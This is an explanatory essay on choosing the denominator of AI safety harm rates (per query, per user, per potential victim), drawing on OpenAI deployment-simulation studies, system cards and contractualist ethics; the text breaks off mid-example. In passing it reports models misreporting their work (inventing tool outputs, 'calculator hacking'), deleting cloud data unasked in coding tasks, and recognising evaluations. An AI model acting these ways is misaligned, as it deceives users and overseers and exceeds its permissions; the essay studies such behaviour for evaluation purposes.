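# Whose traffic should a safety evaluation represent: users, queries or potential victims

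## What a harm rate is an average over

A safety evaluation tests whether, and how often, an AI system does harm. The result is usually a harm rate, the percentage of cases in which, for instance, a chatbot encouraged someone to hurt themselves or lied about what it had done. Developers publish harm rates when they release a new model, and outside auditors calculate their own. Both use these rates to judge whether one version is safer than another.

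A harm rate is an average over a population of cases, and an evaluator can choose from at least three populations: queries, users or potential victims. A query is a single user message that the system answers. A potential victim is anyone whom a response or action of the system could harm, whether or not that person has ever used it. In the example below, one week of traffic from one system gives a harm rate of 0.036% or 1.9%, depending on the population, even though the same responses are counted as harmful in both cases.

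### How evaluators arrive at the percentage

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to predict how often several new versions of ChatGPT would misbehave in production traffic, meaning the real requests and responses of a deployed system. They drew user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with an older model and cut off everything after each drawn message. The new model then wrote the next response, and a grader (here another AI model, though it can be a person) labelled whether that response showed a given kind of misbehaviour. The harm rate is the number of responses labelled as misbehaviour divided by the number graded. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader over real traffic to check the forecast.

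Grading is one source of error in a harm rate. Williams and colleagues note that their rates come from fixed grading procedures, which may be imperfect. Human graders are imperfect too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. The company adds that when the events are very rare, small differences in measurement can noticeably change the figures it reports.

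The grader determines only the numerator of a harm rate. To define the denominator, evaluators can borrow terms from statistics. The *target distribution* is the population of cases, with their weights, that the evaluator wants the result to describe. The *unit* is whatever counts once in that population, such as a query, a user or a person. The *estimand* is the exact quantity the evaluator wants to estimate, which they state before choosing a method of estimating it. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart argue that every quantitative study should state this quantity in terms that "exist outside of any statistical model". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise has researchers define it before they collect data.

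The *sampling frame* is the part of the population that a sample can reach, and it is often smaller than the target population. Williams and colleagues could sample only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded business accounts, programmers' direct access to the model, the "Temporary Chats" that users can choose for privacy, and any conversation with a file attached. Although they analysed about 1.3 million conversations, they describe their estimates as most representative of this filtered traffic.

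*Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a survey on measuring what appears in AI-generated answers, distinguishes changing the sample from changing the estimand. If the evaluator has fixed an outside population in advance, a new sample changes the estimate and perhaps its bias, but not the estimand. New weights do change the estimand when the population is defined as the test set and its weights.

A safety benchmark is a fixed collection of test prompts. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes in its *New Report* of February 2026 between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators often publish one number without specifying which they mean, and neither measures how often a model fails in real use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks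 and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the share of prompts that a model passes or fails. They propose multiplying the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse by how common such prompts are in real traffic. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of the self-harm prompts in one benchmark and 95.1% of the hate prompts. After the correction, the estimates are about 1 and 7 failures per 100,000 queries, respectively. The formula measures prevalence as a share of queries, so anyone who applies the correction has also chosen queries as the unit, perhaps without noticing.

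### One invented week

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users in a given week. They fall into three groups, and within each group everybody behaves alike.

| Group | Users | Messages each | Harm rate | All messages | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 9,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 90,000 | 90 |
| Heavy work users | 990 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 990,000 | 99 |
| Users in crisis | 10 | 200 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
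| Total | 10,000 | | | 1,082,000 | 389 |

The *per-query rate* is the share of all responses that are harmful, each response counting once. Here it is 389 out of 1,082,000, or about 0.036%.

The *mean per-user rate* is the share of each user's responses that are harmful, averaged over users so that each counts equally. If 9,000 users have a rate of 0.1%, 990 have 0.01% and ten have 10%, the mean is about 0.10%, nearly three times the per-query rate.

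The *share of users affected* is the share of users who got at least one harmful response in the period. A user with n messages and a harm rate of r escapes entirely with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, if the responses are independent of one another. So about 1% of casual users get at least one, as do 9.5% of work users and practically everyone in crisis. That makes roughly 194 people, or 1.9%. (Independence probably overstates the figure. In practice harmful responses are likely to bunch together in a few bad conversations, and the same 389 would then reach fewer people.)

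The mean per-user rate and the share of users affected have the same unit but differ by a factor of nineteen, so saying that an evaluation "represents users" does not specify which quantity it estimates.

These calculations also assume a perfect grader. A grader that wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 harmless responses would add about 540 false alarms to the 389 real cases.

The ten users in crisis are a thousandth of the users and send about 0.2% of the messages, but they receive 51% of the harmful responses. Nobody could infer their situation from any of the three percentages. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly warns that an average effect near zero in a trial can coexist with large effects in some subgroups. The choice of denominator also matters in real traffic. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among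 0.07% of weekly users and in 0.01% of messages.

### Where the gap between the averages comes from

The per-query rate and the mean per-user rate differ by an amount that has an exact formula. Let n be a user's number of queries and r that user's harm rate. A user then receives n × r harmful responses, and dividing the total of these by the total number of queries gives

per-query rate = mean(n × r) / mean(n)

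By the definition of covariance, mean(n × r) equals mean(n) × mean(r) + Cov(n, r). Substitute that into the line above, note that mean(r) is just the mean per-user rate, and the result is

per-query rate − mean per-user rate = Cov(n, r) / mean(n)

The covariance measures whether people who use the system more also tend to have a higher harm rate. If usage and harm rate have no linear relation, the covariance is zero and the averages agree. If heavy users tend to have safer conversations, the covariance is negative and the per-query rate is lower, while the per-query rate is higher if long use goes with more harm. In the invented week, the average user sends 108.2 messages and the covariance is about −0.070, so the gap is −0.065 percentage points, which matches 0.036 minus 0.101.

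When the covariance is split by group, the work users contribute −0.080, slightly more than the whole gap. The users in crisis offset some of this, contributing +0.009, because they send almost twice as many messages as the average user. They make up 51% of the per-query rate but only about 10% of the mean per-user rate, so counting each user once gives this small group less protection here than counting each query.

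Medical statisticians face this problem in cluster-randomised trials, in which researchers assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment instead of individual people. A trial can count every patient once or every hospital once, just as an evaluator can count every message once or every user once. *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (2022) writes the patient-weighted average by giving each cluster the weight n / mean(n), which is equivalent to the first formula above. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Blette and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for a difference in proportions, the two averages differ when the treatment's effect depends on cluster size. It also reanalyses a published trial, where one estimand gave an odds ratio of 1.38 (p = 0.17) and another gave 1.83 (p = 0.03), so the choice of estimand determined whether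 the result passed the usual threshold for significance. Some of that difference may come from a separate choice between comparing the treatments within each cluster and comparing them over all patients together.

### When the denominator grows

Suppose the work users delegate more of their jobs to the chatbot and send ten times as many messages, while their harm rate stays at 0.01%. The week then has 9,992,000 messages and 1,280 harmful responses, and the per-query rate falls from 0.036% to about 0.013%.

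Nobody is harmed less than before, and the work users are harmed more, since they now receive 990 harmful responses instead of 99. The mean per-user rate does not change. The share of users affected rises to about 7.3%, because someone who sends 10,000 messages at this rate has a 63% chance of receiving at least one harmful response. A company could truthfully announce that its harm rate had fallen by almost two thirds in a week when the number of harmful responses had more than tripled.

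The announcement would correctly report that the average message is safer, which someone deciding whether to send one more ordinary work message might want to know. But it wouldn't show whether the system does less harm in total.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) deals with a real case of this kind, an estimate that draws on OpenAI's figures for conversations about self-harm. Harm per exposure fell by a little under half while exposure roughly tripled. The framework's label for that combination is "mitigating", with a note that absolute harm is increasing. (The growth there was in the number of people exposed, where in the invented week it is in messages per person.)

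Social media companies have faced the same criticism for years. Meta reports the "prevalence" of rule-breaking content as a share of all views on its platforms. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, objects in *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* that high rates of harmful content can hide "behind a huge denominator", and the State of Tennessee alleges in a complaint against Meta that the low prevalence figures mislead consumers. A better denominator would not settle the whole dispute, because part of it is about which content counts as harmful.

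### When the person harmed is not a user

In a variation on the original week, one additional user asks the chatbot for 30 degrading images, each of a different real person. All 30 requests succeed. None of the people in the images uses the chatbot.

The per-query rate rises from 0.036% to 0.039%. The share of users affected rises only because one more user is counted, and that user is the one doing the harm. Thirty more people have been harmed, which is three times the number of users in crisis. If all 30 images had shown the same person, there would be one victim instead of 30, but every figure that counts queries or users would be the same.

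| | Original week | Work users send ten times as much | Original week plus the image-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-query rate | 0.036% | 0.013% | 0.039% |
| Mean per-user rate | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Share of users affected | 1.9% | 7.3% | 1.9% |
| Harmful responses | 389 | 1,280 | 419 |
| Non-users harmed | 0 | 0 | 30 |

If the evaluation represents potential victims, the unit is a person who could be harmed, which includes both the users in crisis and the people in the images. The evaluation might estimate the number of people harmed in a week, or the share of a stated population, such as a country's residents, who were harmed. The number is usually easier to interpret, because it is seldom clear how many people could have ended up in such an image.

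### Why the choice is partly a moral one

More data would not settle which row of the table an evaluator should report. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) states that "neither the data nor the algorithm determines the target."

The choice of average can change which improvement a developer makes first. Suppose engineers have time either to halve the harm rate of casual users, which prevents 45 harmful responses, or to halve the harm rate of users in crisis, which prevents 100. Engineers who track the per-query rate will help the users in crisis, because that fix lowers the rate by 26%, compared with 12% for the other. Engineers who track the mean per-user rate will help the casual users, because that fix lowers the mean by 45%, compared with 5%. The fix for users in crisis has practically no effect on the share of users who get at least one harmful response, because each of them sends 200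 messages and, even at the halved rate of 5%, is still practically certain to get one.

The choice between the per-query rate and the mean per-user rate can turn on an ethical disagreement. Thinking that every harmful response matters equally is a reason to prefer the per-query rate, while thinking that a system owes each person the same standard of safety, however much they use it, is a reason to prefer the mean per-user rate. *Science, Values, and Risk* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997) gives an older example, taken from Wilson and Crouch. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much less dangerous as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but marginally more dangerous as measured by deaths per employee. Deaths per ton may be the better measure for a government that needs a certain amount of coal, but a union leader may care more about deaths per worker. Yu and colleagues make a related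 point about AI when they call safety benchmarks normative, in that a more capable model can count as worse because of the harm it makes possible.

Once an evaluator has decided what the figure is for, some denominators are wrong. Kahan and colleagues observe that a researcher who wants to know how many patients a treatment would save needs the average over patients, and that an unweighted analysis of hospital averages may give a biased answer to that question.

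### Correcting for unequal chances of selection

An evaluator can correct for a sample that doesn't resemble the target by weighting each case by the inverse of its *inclusion probability*, the chance that the case enters the sample. Suppose an auditor grades all 2,000 messages from the users in crisis and a random one in a hundred of the other 1,080,000. The sample has 12,800 messages with about 202 harmful responses, a raw share of 1.6%, which is some 44 times too high as an estimate of the per-query rate. Counting each message from the thinly sampled part a hundred times, in both the numerator and the denominator, gives an estimate of 0.036% on average. This estimate is noisy, because one extra harmful response in the thinly sampled part adds a hundred to the count. Weighting can also convert an estimate for one target into an estimate for another. Drawing messages uniformly from a log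 selects users in proportion to how many messages they sent, so dividing each message by its sender's total makes every user count equally. *Saturation in G* (2026) describes the equivalent step for trials, where inverse cluster-size weights turn an average over individuals into an average over clusters.

None of this helps with cases whose inclusion probability is zero. Suppose the ten users in crisis have all opted out of data collection, so their messages lie outside the sampling frame. An auditor who grades every remaining message covers 99.8% of the traffic, finds 189 harmful responses, and reports a rate of 0.0175%, about half the true rate. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) sets out a formula from Meng (2018) that explains how such a small gap can cause such a large error. The error of a sample average is the product of three terms: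 the correlation between a case's outcome and its presence in the data, the square root of the ratio of missing to recorded cases, and the standard deviation of the outcome. For the auditor these are about −0.23, 0.043 and 0.019, which multiply to an error of −0.018 percentage points. Few messages are missing, but they received harmful responses far more often than the rest, and the auditor cannot learn that from the recorded messages. The thirty people in the images pose a harder version of the problem, because an evaluator can find them only through the requests that harmed them, and a message log doesn't list the people who might be harmed next.

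## The case for sampling queries

Much of the case for sampling queries is that a message log lists every query, but not the people a system might harm next. If an evaluator draws queries uniformly at random from the log, each has the same inclusion probability, so the share of harmful responses in the sample estimates the per-query rate without weighting.

The moral argument for sampling queries is that a harmful response should count the same whoever receives it. Averaging per-user harm rates gives less weight to responses that go to heavy users. One harmful response raises a user's harm rate by a tenth if they sent ten messages and by a thousandth if they sent a thousand, so the same dangerous advice counts a hundredth as much when it goes to the heavier user. Anyone who thinks the advice is equally bad in both cases has a good reason to count queries.

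Evaluators can also multiply a per-query rate by the number of queries to estimate total harmful responses. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, a billion responses contain about 100,000 harmful ones. Meta's prevalence figure, which counts views of posts, can be scaled up in the same way. To get a total from a mean per-user rate, the evaluator must also know how harm rates vary with usage.

Sampling queries also lets an evaluator assess each message on its own, without identifying users. A per-user rate requires linking each person's messages over a week or a month. Williams and colleagues used software to remove account identifiers and other identifying information from every conversation before it entered their evaluation.

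The sampling error is also easy to calculate. If a random sample contains k independent harmful responses, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√k. That is about 10% for a hundred harmful responses and about 50% for four, which is why behaviour too rare to show up in the sample needs other methods.

A per-query forecast is easy to check against real traffic after release. OpenAI has done this for several models, and its results are the best available evidence on how well query sampling works.

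### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They draw user messages at random from conversations with a deployed model, Y, and have a candidate model, X, answer them. X sees the original conversation up to the drawn message (the *prefix*) and responds in a copy of the production environment, including tools such as web search. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and the researchers then fix a grader for each category. The share of responses that a grader flags is the forecast for X's real traffic.

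In the paper's notation, the forecast for category c is r_c(X → Y), and the rate it is meant to predict is r_c(X). The two match only if the queries people sent to Y resemble the ones they will send to X, and X behaves in the copied environment as it would in production.

The grader labels only the last response, and the earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model. The simulation therefore can't show whether the new model would have made a conversation worse five turns earlier. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but the estimates did not meaningfully improve.

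The study covers 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 come from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each come from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories, 11 concern what OpenAI calls disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the other nine concern some form of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool.

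The usual alternative to sampling queries is to test on deliberately hard prompts, which gives very different numbers. GPT-5.1 failed 29.4% of OpenAI's hard harassment prompts, but in production the grader flagged harassment in only 0.0704% of responses. The first figure is about 400 times the second. OpenAI collected the hard prompts from cases that earlier models had handled badly, so a high failure rate is expected, but it can't be used to estimate the rate in production.

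Real queries also look less like a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify conversations as tests or ordinary use, it classified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations. On this and two other measures of whether a model can tell it is being evaluated, the simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of production.

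### How good the forecasts were

The least demanding test is whether the simulation predicts the direction of a change. In the 13 cases where the production rate of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5 times from one model to the next, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the hard prompts.

Half of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model failed any of the hard extremism prompts, so the test predicted neither a rise nor a fall, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the hard prompts in 7. The headline comparison also includes only changes that meet the 1.5 threshold, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparisons, with changes of any size, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.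 The simulation still looks better, but its lead is smaller than in the headline percentages.

Predicting the rate itself is a harder test for the simulation. Across 60 combinations of category and model, the correlation between predicted and realised rates on a log scale was 0.91. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are many times as common as others in every release, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For the 20 rates that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4, the simulation gives a correlation of about 0.88, while carrying forward the rates of GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study, gives about 0.87.

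The researchers had preregistered a version of this comparison as their main hypothesis, and the data did not support it. The simulation beat the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). Their score measures how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecast were true, which gives common kinds of misbehaviour a lot of weight. Two categories accounted for most of the simulation's shortfall. One was fabricated facts, where the simulation predicted 127 per 100,000 responses and GPT-5.2's rate had been 268, but the realised rate was 322.

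The other was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

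The simulation did better where rates had changed, with the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. So it seems useful mainly when a new model behaves differently from the old one. A forecast matters most for those releases, even if a developer can't identify them beforehand.

The breakdown of the errors is probably the most useful result for deciding whether to sample queries. The researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4, so any remaining gap had to come from the copied environment or from chance. They also ran GPT-5.4 on both old and new prefixes in the same environment to isolate the effect of using an older model's queries. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect copy, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The older model's queries were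 a tolerable substitute for the newer model's, at least between models as similar as these.

However, a per-query rate is specific to the period in which it was measured. For the median category, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may reflect OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions rather than changes in what people asked.

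The study's own history is a reason to make forecasts that someone can check. The researchers filed a first set of predictions on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the pipeline and filed a second set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found that they had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 instead of 267.7. The error had favoured the simulation, and correcting it eliminated the simulation's average advantage over the previous rate.

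### Published rates and their denominators

OpenAI has since included similar estimates in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. The table gives rates from three of the 2026 cards and, for comparison, the rate that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4.

| Model | Rate per 100,000 | Denominator | Source of the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.4 for harassment, measured | Responses | ChatGPT users |
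| GPT-5.5 | 56 for harassment, forecast | Conversation turns | ChatGPT users |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.6 for harassment, forecast | Conversation turns | ChatGPT users, text only |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 for serious misaligned actions, simulated | Final turns of coding sessions | OpenAI employees |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 for serious misaligned actions, simulated | Coding tasks | OpenAI employees |

Harassment almost certainly did not fall by 85% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, even though the harassment rows alone show a drop of that size. When OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares the two models within a single version of the pipeline, the only significant changes in disallowed content are a rise in sexual content and a fall in bad responses about mental health. OpenAI had changed the pipeline substantially since its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which warned of "significant biases" in its estimates.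 OpenAI writes that these changes prevented it from fairly checking the GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened. Two rates with the same denominator are comparable only if the grader and the rest of the pipeline also stay the same.

All the harassment forecasts describe the model's output before OpenAI's other safeguards act on it, so OpenAI expected the rate in production to be lower. Even with a clear denominator, these numbers estimate how often the model writes something harmful, and fewer of those responses may reach a user.

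The coding rows raise a different problem because queries differ enormously in size. A message to a chatbot may be a greeting, while a single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, any of which might delete or leak something, yet each counts once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. A serious flag marks an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. These counts are useful for comparing the two models because the tasks are identical, but the rate of flags per task means little without knowing how long the tasks were. The rate also isn't comparable with the GPT-5.5 figure, partly because OpenAI had meanwhile raised the number of misalignment categories it tracks from 6 to 11.

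The simulation may also be less convincing in coding than in chat. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so differences between models may explain some of the gap. OpenAI gives more weight to another test, in which a model was asked to pick the real session out of a pair. The model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

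### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Auditors outside a company usually have no production log to sample. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a substitute, WildChat, which is a public dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT and asked users for permission to publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, had five of the company's recent models rewrite the last response in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in production.

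The typical error was about a factor of three, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. That bound is loose, but the rates span four orders of magnitude. In a related comparison, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time.

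Old queries can also reveal faults that first appear in later models. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, well after users wrote the WildChat prompts, but GPT-5.1 did it about as often on those prompts as in deployment.

The predictions were much worse for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, meaning systems that carry out longer tasks with tools. They report errors about 37 times as large there as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times that they report across all the misalignment categories, most of which are among those six. The two figures were presumably averaged differently, and a few production rates close to zero could greatly inflate a raw ratio. The weakness is still real, because a second measure, designed to cope with low counts, also showed significantly larger errors for the agentic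 categories, but the 37-fold figure is not a reliable estimate of its size.

This weakness is unsurprising because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a grader found anything wrong with the response. For the 11 models that appear in both rankings, the order was almost the same as in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to draw out dangerous behaviour (rank correlation 0.97). One explanation is that ordinary queries reveal something general about how safe a model is. Another, which Sheahan and Carroll call more cautious, is that common faults such as hallucination or poor judgement about when to refuse drive both rankings. They don't know which is right. If the second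 is, the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious failures, and a ranking by overall per-query rate will probably reflect mostly common faults.

### Multiplying benchmark scores by prevalence

Yu and colleagues propose correcting safety benchmarks by multiplying a model's failure rate on a kind of request by the prevalence of such requests. The product, which they call a calibrated frequency, approximates a per-query rate without requiring new model responses. An auditor can take refusal rates from a published benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, as Yu and colleagues do. Without the correction, a 1% failure rate looks the same for a kind of request that makes up 6% of traffic as for one that makes up 0.05%.

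However, two of the four worked examples in their main table are wrong. For Claude 3 Haiku, the table gives a refusal rate of 80.6% for violence and extremism, a prevalence of 0.79%, and a product of about 1.15%. But multiplying the 19.4% of queries not refused by the prevalence gives about 0.15%. For sexual content, the table gives a refusal rate of 84.8%, a prevalence of 5.93%, and a product of 0.12%, which should be 0.90%. The appendix explains the discrepancy, because it lists the two refusal rates the other way round.

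| Category | Refusal rate, main table | Refusal rate, appendix | Prevalence | Product, main table | Product from appendix rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1.15% | 0.12% |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 80.6% | 5.93% | 0.12% | 1.15% |

The main table evidently has both the refusal rates and the products in the wrong rows, each swapped with the other row's, and a copy of the paper from August 2026 still had the mistake. The general point still holds, because calibrated frequencies differ by orders of magnitude between categories with similar refusal rates. But a developer who trusted the main table would think violence was the larger source of exposure, when sexual content is nearly ten times larger by this method.

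Yu and colleagues write that the correction preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, where every model's failure rate gets the same multiplier, but the ranking can change when the categories are added together. In their data, Claude 3 Opus refuses 84.4% of the benchmark's prompts and Meta's smaller Llama 3 model refuses 70.9%. Opus refuses more often in three of the four categories, but for sexual content it refuses 68.8% of prompts and Llama refuses 80.2%. Because sexual content is much more common in WildChat than the other three categories, the calibrated failure frequencies sum to about 2.0% for Opus and 1.4% for Llama. Opus is therefore safer by refusal rate, but Llama is safer by expected failures per query. Which measure should guide a purchase depends on whether an unrefused sexual request is as bad as an unrefused request about self-harm, and query counts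 don't measure severity.

The formula also assumes that a model fails on real requests as often as it does on the benchmark's prompts in the same category. There is little reason to expect this, because people who write benchmarks don't try to imitate ordinary requests. And the formula counts every request the model doesn't refuse as producing a harmful response, and leaves out harmful responses to innocent-looking requests.

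The formula gives nearly 3,000 failures per 100,000 queries for sexual content with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Williams and colleagues measured between 53 and 110 disallowed sexual responses per 100,000 in production for the four GPT-5 models. Newer models, different users and a narrower definition could each account for part of that gap, so the comparison doesn't refute the formula. Yu and colleagues acknowledge WildChat's sampling bias and offer the calculation only as an illustration. Still, an auditor who can afford to run the model would do better to replay WildChat conversations, as Sheahan and Carroll did, because that measures the failure rate on real requests instead of assuming it.

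### Whom the sample represents

All of this evidence comes from part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues counted only conversations with the company's Thinking models, which reason before they answer. They excluded users who opted out, OpenAI employees, business accounts, Temporary Chats, conversations with attachments, Codex (the company's coding agent) and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models.

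These exclusions have decent reasons, mostly privacy and technical limits, and the researchers ran a separate study of employees' Codex traffic. The exclusions could raise or lower the measured harm rate. Businesses probably send many routine requests, so including them might lower the per-query rate for disallowed content without making anyone safer. People who opt out or open a Temporary Chat may be more likely to have something sensitive to discuss or something to hide. The effect of excluding API traffic is the hardest to guess, since the user might be on a companion app or a medical service and may not know that it runs on OpenAI's model.

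The checks after release don't help here, because OpenAI compared its forecasts with later traffic that had passed through the same filters. A good match shows that the method works for these conversations, but not whether it works for others.

How much this matters depends on the size of the excluded share, which Williams and colleagues do not report. If the excluded share is s and its harm rate is k times the published rate, the overall rate is 1 + s(k − 1) times the published one. For example, if 30% of traffic is excluded and its harm rate is five times the published rate, the overall rate is 2.2 times the published one. It is hard to measure k without reading conversations that users have asked to keep private. But calculating s only requires counting messages, so a company could publish it without reading any of them. Outsiders could then at least work out how wrong the published rate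 would be under different guesses about k.

WildChat has a different sampling frame, which includes only people who agreed to have their conversations published. Sheahan and Carroll had expected that such people might not bring their more sensitive problems to the chatbot, and the roughly threefold error includes any effect this had.

Even within the sampling frame, a uniform sample of queries represents messages rather than people. In the invented week from the previous section, heavy work users are about 10% of users but would supply about 91% of the sample. If an evaluator drew 100,000 messages, around 185 would come from the ten users in crisis, and about 18 of the responses to those would be harmful, which is enough to notice. But the evaluator has removed the account identifiers, which was one advantage of counting queries, and so cannot tell how many people received the 18 harmful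 responses.

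## The case for counting users

Advocates of counting users think an evaluation should show whether 18 harmful responses went to 18 people or all to one, because people, not messages, suffer harm. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes an extreme version of this thought from C. S. Lewis, who argues that if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody has a toothache twice as bad, so "there is no such thing as a sum of suffering".

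Taken literally, Lewis's remark would rule out averages over users too, since nobody experiences an average. The case for counting users rests only on the weaker claim that harm matters because of its effect on people's lives, and that a harm rate should therefore describe what happens to people.

A rate per person is also closer to what most people want to know. A parent deciding whether a teenager should use a chatbot cares about the chance that something goes wrong for that teenager over the next year. To get this from the per-query rate, the parent has to guess how many messages the teenager will send and assume they are as risky as the average message. Other people's routine messages can push the per-query rate down without making the teenager safer, as in the invented week when the work users sent ten times as many.

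### One complaint at a time

Contractualists argue for considering people one by one. On their theory, developed mainly by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action is right if and only if one could justify it to each person. They compare individual complaints and don't add them up. Given a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache, they would save Ann, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers.

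Most real choices involve risks instead of certain harms. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) extends the theory to such cases with a view called ex ante contractualism, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows the outcome. As Rüger explains it, a person's complaint against a risk is their complaint against the harm itself, discounted by how unlikely the harm is for them. Frick's example is a virus that will kill a million children unless they all get one of three vaccines.

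| | What happens | Expected deaths | Strongest complaint in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child survives, with one leg paralysed | 0 | Certain paralysis of a leg |
| Vaccine 2 | Each child has a 0.1% chance of dying and is otherwise unharmed | 1,000 | A 0.1% risk of death |
| Vaccine 3 | 1,000 children, known by name, die and the rest are unharmed | 1,000 | Certain death |

Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. He reaches this ranking by considering each child's interests separately. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 for a child and Vaccine 1 has a value of 8. The same is true for each of the million children, so a doctor who chooses Vaccine 2 can tell every child that it was the best choice for them. With Vaccine 3, the doctor couldn't say this to the thousand children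 who would die.

Vaccines 2 and 3 have the same expected death rate per dose (0.1%) and the same average risk per child, so an evaluator would miss the difference between them whether they counted doses or averaged over children. Frick's argument uses the person as the unit, but it concerns each person's own risk, which an average doesn't show.

In the invented week, the argument is hard to use in defense of the mean per-user rate. Engineers who track that rate will halve the harm rate of casual users before that of users in crisis, but a contractualist would help the users in crisis first. Each user in crisis can expect about 20 harmful responses a week, and halving the rate would spare them ten. A casual user can expect 0.01 and would be spared 0.005. If the responses are equally bad, the users in crisis have by far the stronger complaint, so the contractualist makes the same choice as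 engineers who track the per-query rate. The argument better supports publishing how risk varies between users, which matters most when a few people bear much of the harm.

Frick's reasoning better supports using the share of users affected, because that measure averages each user's chance of getting at least one harmful response. But it too can lead developers to neglect the people at greatest risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses a conflict that the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose identified between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. In the invented week, about 184 of the 194 affected users are not in crisis, so a developer who wants to reduce the number of people affected should work on the low-risk groups. John argues that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many cases like this, but perhaps not all.

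### What the evaluator knows

The main objection to Frick's view is that the strength of a complaint can depend on what the decision-maker knows. Rüger imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and the others of heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with disfigurements that leave them at 9.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. If you refuse to choose, all 26 die.

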